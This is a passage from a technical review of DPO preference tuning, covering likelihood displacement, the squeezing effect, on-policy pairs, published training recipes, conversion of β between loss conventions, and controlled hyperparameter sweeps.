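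For that test, the team took sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference data set, at five levels of the score, and ran DPO on each set separately. In every model, sets with higher scores produced larger falls in the probability of the preferred answers, and in the lowest-scoring sets that probability rose. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the falls, although earlier work had suggested it would. Similar wording is therefore a poor guide to which pairs cause displacement. Length is a better clue, because high-scoring pairs often had a rejected answer longer than the preferred one.

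### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every request in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred answer; otherwise, a reward model chose between the two. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on requests not used in training.

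The models already refused most of the requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. DPO pushed one refusal down relative to the other, much as it pushed "Never" down relative to "No", and compliant answers became more likely. Deciding ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's preferences did not cause the effect. Training only on pairs of compliant answers also lowered the refusal rate.

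The team reversed the result by choosing better pairs. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, after correcting for length, DPO raised the refusal rates, and keeping up to 15% worked about as well. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. The drawback of filtering is that it discards at least 85% of the data, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that similar pairs may still carry useful information even where a margin-based loss handles them badly. A developer tuning against flattery could start with a cruder filter and drop the pairs in which both answers flatter the user or both correct them.

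### Pushing down an answer that was already unlikely

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe another mechanism, which they call the squeezing effect. It follows from softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. Suppose one training step pushes down a rejected option $l$ and does nothing else. In their simplified model with fixed embeddings, the scores $z$ change by

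$$\Delta z_i = k\,p_i \quad (i \neq l), \qquad \Delta z_l = -k\,(1 - p_l)$$

where $p_i$ is the current probability of option $i$, and $k$ is the learning rate times the squared length of the embedding. Every other option gains score in proportion to the probability it already has, so the most probable one gains most. With $k = 1$, a single step gives these results for an unlikely and for a likely rejected option:

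| Option | Unlikely rejected option | Likely rejected option |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable alternative | 80% → 89.1% | 40% → 57.3% |
| Second alternative | 14% → 8.1% | 14% → 15.5% |
| Third alternative | 5% → 2.6% | 6% → 6.1% |
| Rejected | 1% → 0.2% | 40% → 21.1% |

The unlikely option starts with a probability of only 1%, yet pushing it down raises the top option by nine percentage points, nearly all of which come from the other two options. If the preferred answer is one of those two, its probability falls. If the rejected option was likely to begin with, all the alternatives become more likely.

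DPO also pushes the preferred answer up. At the first token, both answers follow the same text, so the upward push cancels the squeeze on the other options. Once the answers diverge, the model predicts their tokens from different preceding texts, so the cancellation is incomplete. Ren and Sutherland leave how the upward and downward pushes interact to later work.

Ren and Sutherland tested the prediction on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They ran DPO on 5,000 pairs of answers that the models had not written, and tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of answer. The log-probability of the preferred answer rose at first and then fell, while its margin over the rejected answer kept growing. To find out where the probability had gone, they took the model's most probable token at each position of the preferred answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose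 from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, so the model was giving much more probability to its own top choice, whether or not that choice was good. They suggest that this could explain why some tuned models repeat phrases.

Ren and Sutherland also tested the cause by running SFT on both the preferred and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began. The other answers then lost probability more slowly. Before DPO, this model won about 47% of comparisons with a model given ordinary SFT. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. Its advantage was smaller after six passes, but the reversal is good evidence that the squeezing effect does damage in long DPO runs on answers from other models.

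Later papers extend the finding. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes squeezing in models that handle images and text to "easy negatives", rejected answers that already have a low probability under the model. *SPS* (2026) argues that the same effect narrows a model's range of answers during reinforcement learning.

### What short runs and low learning rates can do

A low learning rate slows displacement but does not remove it. Razin and colleagues analyse the limit of very small steps, and the preferred answer can still fall there. In the table above, a step one-tenth as large would raise the top option from 80% to only 81.2%, but ten such steps would raise it to about 90%.

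Run length also matters because the probability of the preferred answer tends to rise before it falls. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that this probability rose slowly and then declined in its own run. Stopping early could therefore keep the probability near its peak.

The tests support the advice on run length better than the advice on learning rate. Some of Ren and Sutherland's runs used a DPO rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the same as Zephyr's, and the answers they tracked still lost probability over repeated passes. Their claim that a higher rate amplifies squeezing comes from the formula for the simplified model, not from a comparison of rates. They also found that longer SFT before DPO made the decline steeper, because SFT had left the model's predictions more concentrated, so the same DPO settings can do more damage to one instruction-tuned model than to another.

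### On-policy pairs

If unlikely rejected answers cause squeezing, on-policy pairs should reduce it, since a model rarely generates answers to which it assigns low probability. Yan, Miao and colleagues (*3D-Properties*, 2024) tested this in a toy model and in language models. The three Ds in the title are a drastic drop in the rejected answer's probability, the degradation of DPO into only suppressing rejected answers, and the dispersion of probability to answers outside the data.

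The theory starts from the gradient of the loss with respect to each answer's probability. As the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, its gradient grows without limit and the preferred answer's gradient shrinks to zero. Much of this asymmetry comes from using probability rather than log-probability. With respect to log-probability, DPO's gradients for the two answers are equal in size and opposite in sign, and an appendix to the paper reports gradients of similar size for single tokens. The experiments are more informative than this argument.

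The toy model was a small network with four prompts and ten answers, two of which appeared in no pair. The preferred answers first gained probability and then lost it to the two unseen ones. When both the preferred and the rejected answers started out likely, as on-policy answers would, little probability moved to the unseen answers, and the best answer peaked at a probability of about 0.6.

Yan and colleagues trained the language models with one pass of DPO at β = 0.1 on 5,826 pairs of solutions to maths problems. The appendix gives two learning rates, 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁶. The table shows the results for Baichuan2-13B, which got full marks from GPT-4 on 32.2% of test problems before tuning. Changes are in nats per token.

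| Preferred answers from | Rejected answers from | Change in preferred | Change in rejected | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 | Baichuan2 | −0.050 | −0.059 | 37.1% |
| Data set | Baichuan2 | +0.051 | −0.306 | 32.9% |
| Baichuan2 | Qwen | +0.068 | −0.174 | 28.3% |
| Data set | Qwen | +0.085 | −0.116 | 26.8% |

On-policy pairs gave the best score and the smallest fall in the rejected answer's probability, as Yan and colleagues predicted, but they were the only pairs with which the preferred answer became less probable. This evidence is limited because the Baichuan2 answers came from the 33B model in the family, so they were only approximately on-policy for the 13B model. On-policy pairs also did best for the 33B model itself, raising the score from 44.5% to 47.5%, but pairs written entirely by others raised it to 46.6%.

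A small fall is in fact what we should expect when the starting model wrote both answers. No other distribution gives a model's own samples a higher average log-probability than the model itself does, so any change lowers that average. If each pair consists of two random samples, the average change in the preferred answer's log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_w] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[m] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

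The preferred answer's log-probability rises on average only if the average margin is more than twice the KL divergence. This holds exactly for fresh samples and approximately for Yan and colleagues' pairs, which were the best and worst of eight attempts.

On-policy sampling doesn't protect against the other mechanism, similarity between the two answers. Razin and colleagues' refusal pairs were also on-policy, and those runs went badly wrong. The likely reason is how the pairs were selected. Yan and colleagues discarded problems on which all the attempts were good or all were bad, so their pairs contained a real difference in quality, whereas most of the refusal pairs did not. When a model has a settled habit, both of its answers will usually show it, which is the problem Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues faced with flattery.

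### When a fall does no harm

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one. They think it may often be benign in general instruction tuning, because DPO has improved many models despite it. The maths results fit this view. A fall of 0.05 nats per token makes a 200-token solution about 22,000 times less probable as an exact text, yet the model solved more problems. This can happen because a correct solution can be written in many ways, so the probability of any one version matters little.

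A fall in the preferred answer's probability can be desirable. Under the formula for the best model in RLHF, an answer loses probability whenever its reward is below $\beta \log Z(x)$, a threshold that is never lower than the average reward of the starting model's answers. If rewards are spread symmetrically around that average, both answers in a random pair fall below it a quarter of the time, and the best model would then make both less probable. DPO's weakness here is that the pair doesn't show which other answer should gain the probability.

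The benign account is most convincing if the probability lost by the preferred answer goes to paraphrases of it. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives this account some support, because a single training step on one pair raised the probability of the preferred answer and of lightly edited versions of it, and hardly changed that of unrelated answers. In Ren and Sutherland's much longer runs, however, paraphrases of the preferred answer fell faster than the answer itself. A developer who sees the preferred log-probability falling therefore has to sample new answers and score them to tell whether the drop is benign, as Razin and colleagues did when they counted refusals.

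## Published recipes: the settings developers report

Developers who train all of a model's weights with DPO have published learning rates from 7 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ and values of β from 0.1 to 10. These values are hard to compare because the recipes also differ in how they compute the loss, in answer length and in the number of training steps. A β of 5 in one recipe can let the model change more than a β of 0.1 in another.

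### The settings side by side

Three of the recipes in the table below, Zephyr, Llama 3 and Tülu 3, are no longer current. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's models. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published the data, code and settings for a family of models built on Llama 3.1. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which led that project, later made Olmo 3, which has a Think version that writes out its reasoning before answering and an Instruct version that answers directly.

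The 2026 recipes mostly come from groups adapting models that other developers released. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, adapted two of Alibaba's Qwen models for legal, tax and news work at Thomson Reuters. They first used DPO to change how the models handle contested political topics, producing an intermediate model called Snowdon, and later ran two more DPO stages. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) trains models to use software tools, and *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) adapts models to Wolof, a West African language.

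| Model | SFT rate | DPO rate | β | Preference pairs | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B (2023) | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1, summed | 64,000 | 3 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1, summed | – | – |
| Tülu 3 8B (2024) | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5, per token | about 270,000 | 1 |
| Tülu 3 70B (2024) | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5, per token | about 335,000 | 1 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B (2025) | chosen by sweep | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 5, per token | 150,000 | 1 |
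| Olmo 3 Think 32B (2025) | chosen by sweep | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 5, per token | 200,000 | 1 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B (2025) | – | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5, per token | 260,000 | 1 |
| Snowdon (2026) | no SFT | 1 or 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 or 10, per token | – | 1 |
| Wolof models (2026) | – | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 | – | 2 |
| Davinci-Tool 30B (2026) | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | – | 1,150 | 1 |

"Summed" is the ordinary DPO loss, which adds log-probabilities over the whole answer, and "per token" is a variant that averages them. An epoch is one pass through the data. For Snowdon, the table gives the values the team searched over. In the rows from Zephyr to Snowdon, the developers trained the full weights rather than a LoRA adapter.

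The DPO learning rate is 1/40 of the SFT rate in Zephyr, 1/10 in Tülu 3 and 1/2 in Davinci-Tool. Meta used the same rate for both stages of Llama 3. That DPO rate is 20 times Zephyr's at the same β, so a very low rate is common but not necessary for DPO to work.

### Converting β between the two losses

The length-normalised loss divides each answer's change in log-probability by the number of tokens in that answer. Let $\Delta_w$ be the total change for the preferred answer relative to the reference model, $\Delta_l$ the same for the rejected answer, and $|y|$ the length of an answer in tokens. The loss then replaces $\beta m$ with

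$$\beta_{\text{norm}}\left(\frac{\Delta_w}{|y_w|} - \frac{\Delta_l}{|y_l|}\right)$$

If both answers have $L$ tokens, this equals $(\beta_{\text{norm}}/L)\,m$, so the equivalent ordinary β is $\beta_{\text{norm}}/L$. For answers of 500 tokens, a length-normalised β of 5 is equivalent to an ordinary β of 0.01.

On 500-token answers, Tülu 3's β is ten times as loose as Zephyr's, even though its value is fifty times as large. For a preference that holds 90% of the time, the target margin is 220 nats for Tülu 3 and 22 for Zephyr. The two are equally strict only when answers are 50 tokens long.

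Reasoning traces can run to thousands of tokens. At 5,000 tokens, a β of 5 is equivalent to an ordinary β of 0.001, and the target margin rises to 2,200 nats. Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct have the same β in the table, but it restrains Think much less. The change in Think is more likely small because of its learning rate, which is less than a tenth of the 7B Instruct model's.

When the two answers differ in length, no single ordinary β is equivalent to a length-normalised one. If the preferred answer has 500 tokens and the rejected one 250, a length-normalised β of 5 gives each nat a weight of 0.01 for the preferred answer and 0.02 for the rejected one. Lowering the rejected answer's log-probability by one nat then reduces the loss as much as raising the preferred answer's by two. Chen and colleagues accept this because ordinary sums grow with length, so length can affect the margin regardless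 of the answers' quality.

Software libraries also differ in which convention they use by default. Ai2's documentation page *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* gives the length-normalised loss as the default in Ai2's training code. TRL, a widely used library from Hugging Face, defaults to the ordinary loss, according to the documentation hosted by Mintlify. Copying β = 5 from Tülu 3 into TRL's default loss makes the setting 500 times as strict for 500-token answers, with a target margin of only 0.44 nats for the whole pair. Copying β = 0.1 from TRL's default loss into Ai2's is equivalent, for answers of the same length, to an ordinary β of 0.0002, with a target of about 11,000 nats, which no run would reach.

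A single paper can use both conventions. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses summed log-probabilities in its standard DPO setting, but per-token averages with β = 5 in a run on OLMo 2 7B. *GAW-PO* (2026) compares DPO at β = 0.1 with SimPO at β = 10. SimPO is a related method that also averages over tokens and has no reference model.

### Batch size, steps and model size

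A weight can move at most roughly the learning rate times the number of steps, and larger batches mean fewer steps per pass through the data. The Wolof models used ten times Zephyr's learning rate but a batch size of 512 instead of 32. One pass through the same data would take a sixteenth as many steps, so the weights could move only about 60% as far.

Long runs can also make up for a low learning rate. Zephyr took about 6,000 steps in three epochs, so a weight could move by at most 0.003, ignoring learning-rate decay. The Olmo 3 7B Instruct recipe, as *GAW-PO* describes it, has twice Zephyr's rate, but its batches of 128 give only about 2,000 steps, so the same limit is 0.002. In their main setting, the repeated-tuning experiments in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) lasted about 281 steps, at a rate a hundred times Zephyr's.

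Chen and colleagues use a similar product, learning rate times number of training tokens, to describe the strength of an earlier continued-pretraining stage. The product is a crude index, but a better one than the learning rate alone.

By this measure, Olmo 3 Think 7B changed very little. If it also used batches of 128, it trained for about 1,170 steps, and with the learning rate decaying linearly to zero, a weight could move by at most about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A typical weight of 0.02 would round back to its old value when the developers saved the model in bfloat16, though smaller weights could still change. *Olmo 3* still reports gains from the DPO stage, so tiny changes spread across many weights can be enough to alter behaviour.

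Larger models tend to get lower learning rates. Lambert and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the 8B model and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the 70B model. The rates for the two sizes of Olmo 3 Think differ much less, at 8 × 10⁻⁸ and 7 × 10⁻⁸, although the larger model has more than four times as many parameters.

### Why LoRA runs use higher rates

TRL's default DPO rate is 1 × 10⁻⁶, and its documentation recommends about 1 × 10⁻⁵ for adapters such as LoRA. The rate for LoRA is higher because it changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two small matrices, $BA$, where $B$ starts at zero and $A$ starts at small random values, typically about 0.01 in magnitude for a layer with 4,096 inputs.

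Suppose 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ move every number in $B$ by 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is also the most that full training could move a weight. At rank 16, each weight in the original matrix changes by the sum of 16 products of about 5 × 10⁻⁶. If their signs are mixed, the sum is typically about 2 × 10⁻⁵, a twenty-fifth of the largest change full training could make. A higher learning rate makes up the difference. The exact factor depends on the rank and on a multiplier that many programs apply to the product, so there is no fixed conversion between LoRA rates and full-weight rates.

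### Llama 3: several rounds and a modified loss

Grattafiori and colleagues at Meta repeated the cycle of SFT and DPO six times. In each round, people compared answers from the latest models. The team trained mainly on the newest comparisons in the DPO step, so that the pairs stayed close to what the model would write. At each stage they averaged the weights of models from several runs. They preferred DPO to reinforcement learning with a reward model because it needed less computing power for large models and did better at following instructions.

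They changed the loss in two ways. First, they left out formatting tokens, such as the markers that open and end a turn. These tokens appear in both the preferred and the rejected answer, so including them makes the loss push the same token's probability up and down at once. When they were included, the team saw models repeat themselves at the end of an answer or break off abruptly. This agrees with the measurements of Liu and colleagues, in which the token that ends an answer lost more probability than any other.

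The second change was an SFT term with a weight of 0.2, which pushes up the probability of the preferred answer and so works against likelihood displacement. The masked tokens, the extra term and the averaging may all have helped to make Llama 3's high learning rate workable. It is unclear from the recipe which of them mattered, or whether a lower rate would have worked as well.

### Olmo 3: the choice of pairs and when to stop

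The Olmo 3 team found that further SFT on reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B, a strong open model, made Olmo 3 Think worse. The model improved when the team instead trained it on preference pairs, using the same kind of traces as preferred answers and answers from Qwen3 0.6B, a much weaker model, as rejected ones. The idea, called delta learning, is that the difference in quality between the two answers matters more than the quality of either.

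For the Instruct model, the team also wanted pairs judged by GPT-4.1. Their first attempt used a better judge and newer models to write the answers, but it brought no gain or even did harm, probably because the better models made the candidate answers too alike. In their slides *Research in the Wild*, Geng and Lambert (2026) describe the fix, which was to add weak models to the pool on purpose, use the worst answer as the rejected one, and add delta learning pairs. The team also had to counter a bias towards long answers in the preference data.

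According to Geng and Lambert, Hugging Face's developers ended up with a similar preference data set for SmolLM3, a small model released in 2025. They used a different loss, anchored preference optimisation, which considers how the probability of each answer differs from its probability under the reference model, not only the gap between the two answers.

To find the best settings for Olmo 3, the team trained for one epoch and varied both the learning rate and the number of preference pairs, because they had found that stopping early was important for good results. They therefore trained the 7B Think model on 150,000 pairs, although 200,000 were available. Using fewer pairs differs slightly from interrupting a longer run, because a linear schedule brings the learning rate to zero by the end of the shorter run, whereas an interrupted run stops while the steps are still large.

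The team chose among the candidate models by comparing benchmark scores and reading each model's answers to a set of informal questions. Reading the answers can reveal odd habits that the benchmarks miss.

### Thomson: DPO in place of SFT

Chen and colleagues wanted to add professional knowledge to a released instruction-following model without losing its other skills. After continued pretraining, they skipped a separate SFT stage. In their experience, naive SFT "can rapidly degrade generic capability", even with a broad mix of examples that included general replay data, whereas DPO was much more robust.

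This is a useful report from a large project, but it does not show that imitation is harmful in itself. The team cites *CapTrack*, the forgetting benchmark, as evidence that DPO is more robust. Thomson had no separate SFT stage, but its training still included plenty of imitation of example answers. The continued pretraining included examples in the form of instructions, and the DPO loss has an SFT term.

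The SFT term has a large weight for data where an answer must match a strict fact or format, and a small or zero weight for style, helpfulness and refusal data, where many different answers would be good. The team also found that the term made training more stable.

The first DPO stage runs for 382 steps on a broad range of tasks and includes pairs intended to restore skills that earlier stages had weakened. The second runs for 67 steps and trains the model to plan research and use search tools. Chen and colleagues lowered the learning rate, raised β and allowed only one epoch in the second stage to reduce the risk of damaging the first stage's gains. Both stages prepare the model for reinforcement learning, so the team also checked that DPO had not narrowed the model's range of good answers.

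### Advice from services and libraries

OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a guide for customers of its hosted tuning service, describes a β between 0 and 2 and recommends starting at about 1. But its example uses 0.1, with two epochs and batches of 8, and leaves the learning rate to the service.

OpenAI recommends SFT on some of the preferred answers before DPO. It says the model then already favours good answers, so DPO needs smaller changes to the weights and is more stable. TRL's documentation gives similar advice. The Zephyr results showed that this advice is sound for a base model. For a model that already follows instructions, the Thomson team's experience suggests that the extra SFT could lose more general ability than it preserves. OpenAI's own example skips this step and applies DPO directly to GPT-4.1 mini.

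The example is meant to make a customer service assistant friendlier. The training set has 400 pairs, which gives 100 steps. On 50 held-out questions, the average friendliness score rose by 0.45 from 2.53, on a scale from 0 to 4. The guide measures only friendliness, so someone who followed it exactly could not tell whether they had adjusted the model slightly or retrained it.

TRL offers many more settings, including over a dozen losses. By default, it cuts off the combined prompt and answer at 1,024 tokens, which can cause trouble with long answers. Label smoothing, which would give each pair a finite target margin, is off by default.

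Developers reuse default settings from earlier work. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) takes β = 0.1 from the original DPO paper, arguing that a larger value would limit the change in style and a smaller one would risk over-optimisation. This reasoning fits the theory, but a default can become common even if few people have tested the alternatives.

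### What a successful recipe leaves untested

A published recipe is good evidence that its settings can produce a model worth releasing, but not that other settings would have failed, because developers rarely publish their failures in the same detail. The range of settings tried is therefore worth checking. Chen and colleagues looked for the best realignment of Snowdon among settings that preserved general ability, but they tried only two learning rates, 1 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁷, so their result can't show how 1 × 10⁻⁶ would have performed.

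The Wolof team searched more widely, testing four learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and six values of β. To save time, they searched on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, tried the two best combinations on an 8B model, and used the better one for every size up to 14B. They chose checkpoints by their loss on held-out pairs.

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, give reasons to distrust this procedure. They ran grids of DPO settings on five sizes of Qwen3, the same model family, and found that good settings did not transfer reliably between sizes or data sets. At 0.6B, the setting with the lowest held-out loss performed worst in conversation tests. The Wolof team's check on an 8B model reduces this risk somewhat, but it covered only two combinations.

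The SFT stage can also change which DPO settings work. Geng and Lambert describe a case where the weaker of two SFT models became much the stronger after DPO. A developer who applies the DPO half of a recipe to a different SFT model therefore cannot assume that the published settings will work. In *GAW-PO*, for example, SimPO's published learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ was too low for the model to learn anything, and the team had to double it.

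Data proportions transfer no better. Chen and colleagues searched for the best mixture of preference data on their smaller model and then tried it on the larger one. Without further search, it would have done worse there than their hand-picked mixture.

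## Controlled sweeps: what changes with the learning rate, β and training length

In a controlled sweep, researchers train the same model many times, changing only one setting. In most sweeps, as the setting was loosened to let the model change more, its answers first improved and then got worse. The loss of other skills varied far more. At a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model's score on school maths problems fell by 21 percentage points, while a Gemma 2 model's score did not fall.

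### SimPO's search over learning rates

Both results come from *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024). The SimPO loss, which needs no reference model, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\Big)\Big]$$

The number γ sets how far the preferred answer should lead the rejected one. The loss does not penalise moving away from the starting model, so Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate, varied preference data and the general robustness of large models to prevent forgetting.

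The experiments used two versions each of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B: a base model to which the team applied SFT, and the developer's instruction-tuned model. For the instruction-tuned models, the team built on-policy pairs by sampling five answers to each prompt and using a reward model to pick the best and the worst. In preliminary runs with batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128 and one to three epochs, a batch size of 128 and a single epoch worked best. The team then tried four learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for SimPO, DPO and seven other methods.

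The best learning rate for SimPO depended on the starting model. For Mistral, it was 3 × 10⁻⁷ after the team's own SFT and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the released model. For Llama, it was 6 × 10⁻⁷ after the team's SFT and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for the released model. Since 1 × 10⁻⁶ was the highest rate in the search, a somewhat higher one might have done better in conversation. But the rate can't go much higher, because at 1 × 10⁻⁵ SimPO can leave a model writing incoherent or endlessly repeated text.

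The team judged its models mainly on conversation, and the settings that did well there often did badly on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. With five example problems in the prompt, the released Llama 3 solved 68.7% before tuning, 49.8% after DPO and 50.7% after SimPO. The two drops were almost the same size, although DPO has a reference model and SimPO doesn't. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, neither method lowered Llama 3's score by more than 1.5 points. The released Mistral's maths score barely changed with DPO (40.5% to 40.3%) and fell about five points with SimPO.

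The other methods show a similar trade-off on Llama. The four that include an SFT term in the loss kept at least 64.6% on GSM8K, but scored no more than 31.3 on AlpacaEval 2, up from 26.0 before tuning. The five methods without such a term scored between 33.1 and 44.7 on AlpacaEval 2. The methods with an SFT term may have preserved maths ability partly because they changed the model less. Better preference labels eased the trade-off. Relabelling the answers with a stronger reward model raised DPO's score from 40.3 to 48.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 49.8% to 54.5% on GSM8K.

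### Llama 3 and Gemma 2 at the same rates

After the Llama models were released, users reported that the models had become worse at maths and general knowledge. Meng and colleagues therefore trained the released Llama again at lower learning rates, and later applied the method to Google's Gemma-2-9B-it. In both cases, the model generated its own training answers and the same reward model labelled them. The GSM8K and MMLU scores below come from prompts without example questions, so they differ from the scores above.

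| Starting model | Tuning and learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | none | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| | SimPO, 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| | SimPO, 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| | SimPO, 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | none | 51.1 | 87.4 | 72.7 |
| | DPO, 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 67.8 | 88.5 | 72.2 |
| | SimPO, 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.7 | 88.3 | 72.2 |
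| | SimPO, 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 72.4 | 88.0 | 72.2 |
| | SimPO, 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 71.0 | 87.4 | 71.5 |

For Llama, the best learning rate for conversation was clearly not the best for retaining other skills. At 5 × 10⁻⁷, the model achieved two thirds of the highest gain on AlpacaEval 2 and lost only 1.5 points on GSM8K, which is within the sampling error of about two points on 1,319 problems. Doubling the rate raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by another nine points but lowered the GSM8K score by almost twenty. No run used a rate between these two, so we can't tell whether the loss sets in gradually or all at once.

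The damaging run took only 500 steps, one pass through about 64,000 pairs in batches of 128. The team's schedule kept the average learning rate at roughly half its peak, so a weight could move by at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, or little more than 1% of a typical weight of 0.02.

The size of the loss also depends on the test. The Llama model tuned at 1 × 10⁻⁶ lost 6.8 points on MMLU without examples, but only 0.6 with five examples in the prompt. It had probably retained the knowledge but become worse at answering such questions without examples. Examples helped less with maths, and the model still lost 13 points on GSM8K with five in the prompt.

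Unlike Llama, Gemma kept its maths accuracy. GSM8K rose from 87.4 to 88.5 with DPO and 88.0 with the released SimPO model, while MMLU fell from 72.7 to 72.2 with both. The *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card* by Meng, Xia and Chen lists the same figures. The maths gains are too small to distinguish from chance, but a loss like Llama's would have been obvious. Users also preferred the SimPO model, which reached 25th place on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on their votes, against 36th for the original.

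The learning rate cannot explain the contrast, since both sweeps include 1 × 10⁻⁶. Meng and colleagues suspect that the two starting models differ in some underlying way, but they did not test how. Someone tuning a third model cannot know in advance which of the two it will resemble.

Even the Gemma models changed in ways the tuning didn't target. The *gemma-2-9b-it-DPO Model Card* by Meng, Xia and Chen, which gives β as 0.01, reports that the DPO model's answers to MMLU questions were 21% longer than the original model's, while the SimPO model's were 14% shorter. These changes are more than slight, but accuracy hardly moved, so the models hadn't forgotten what they knew.

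### How loose the reference constraint can be

Liu and colleagues varied β for two SFT models, Mistral 7B and Tülu 2 7B, and otherwise followed the Zephyr recipe. The table gives each model's AlpacaEval 2 score and the share of held-out pairs in which it gave the preferred answer the higher probability.

| β | Mistral score | Mistral, correct order | Tülu 2 score | Tülu 2, correct order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
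| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | broke down | 68.0% |

The best β was five to ten times lower than the 0.1 used for Zephyr and Tülu 2, but it was close to values that damaged the model. For Tülu 2, halving β from its best value to 0.01, the best value for Mistral, left the model worse than before DPO, and halving it again left the model unable to write usable text. On answers of 500 tokens, the best value for Mistral constrains the model exactly as weakly as the later Tülu 3 recipe does.

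Liu and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss from each run, which weakens the comparison because the models may differ in training length as well as in β.

Meng and colleagues also found that a lower β improved AlpacaEval 2 scores for Mistral after their own SFT, despite a larger KL divergence. For the released Llama 3, a higher β worked better with SimPO. They suggest that staying close to a weak reference model may bring little benefit. If so, a tighter constraint would make sense for an instruction-tuned model that is already good. This rule is only tentative, because their DPO run on Gemma did well with β as low as 0.01.

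### Tuning β and the learning rate together

A method can look better than another just because its inventors tuned it more carefully. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tried to rule this out by giving eight losses the same hyperparameter search. For each loss, they tried at least six values of β with each of four learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶. They started from Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B models that they had already put through their own SFT.

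When trained with each of the eight tuned losses, the 3B model won between 87.2% and 92.6% of comparisons on summaries of Reddit posts. The choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss. Tuning β alone raised the win rate by 43 percentage points for ASFT, the weakest of the eight, and by seven for ORPO.

Differences were larger for the 8B model on general instructions. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical requests, the SFT model won 2.6% of comparisons with a GPT-4 model. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO won between 19.0% and 21.5%, with margins of error of about two points. All four are pairwise losses, which depend on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. The other four losses raise the likelihood of the preferred answer and lower that of the rejected one separately, and they won 13.5% to 17.3%. If the ranking of the eight losses were random, the four pairwise losses would take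 the top four places with a probability of one in 70.

These results cast some doubt on the claim that SimPO is better than DPO. In its developers' tests, SimPO led DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, but they had tried only three values of β for DPO. After the wider search by Gorbatovski and colleagues, SimPO led by 2.5 points on Arena-Hard with the 8B model, and the margins of error overlapped. SimPO was still the strongest method on Arena-Hard with Mistral.

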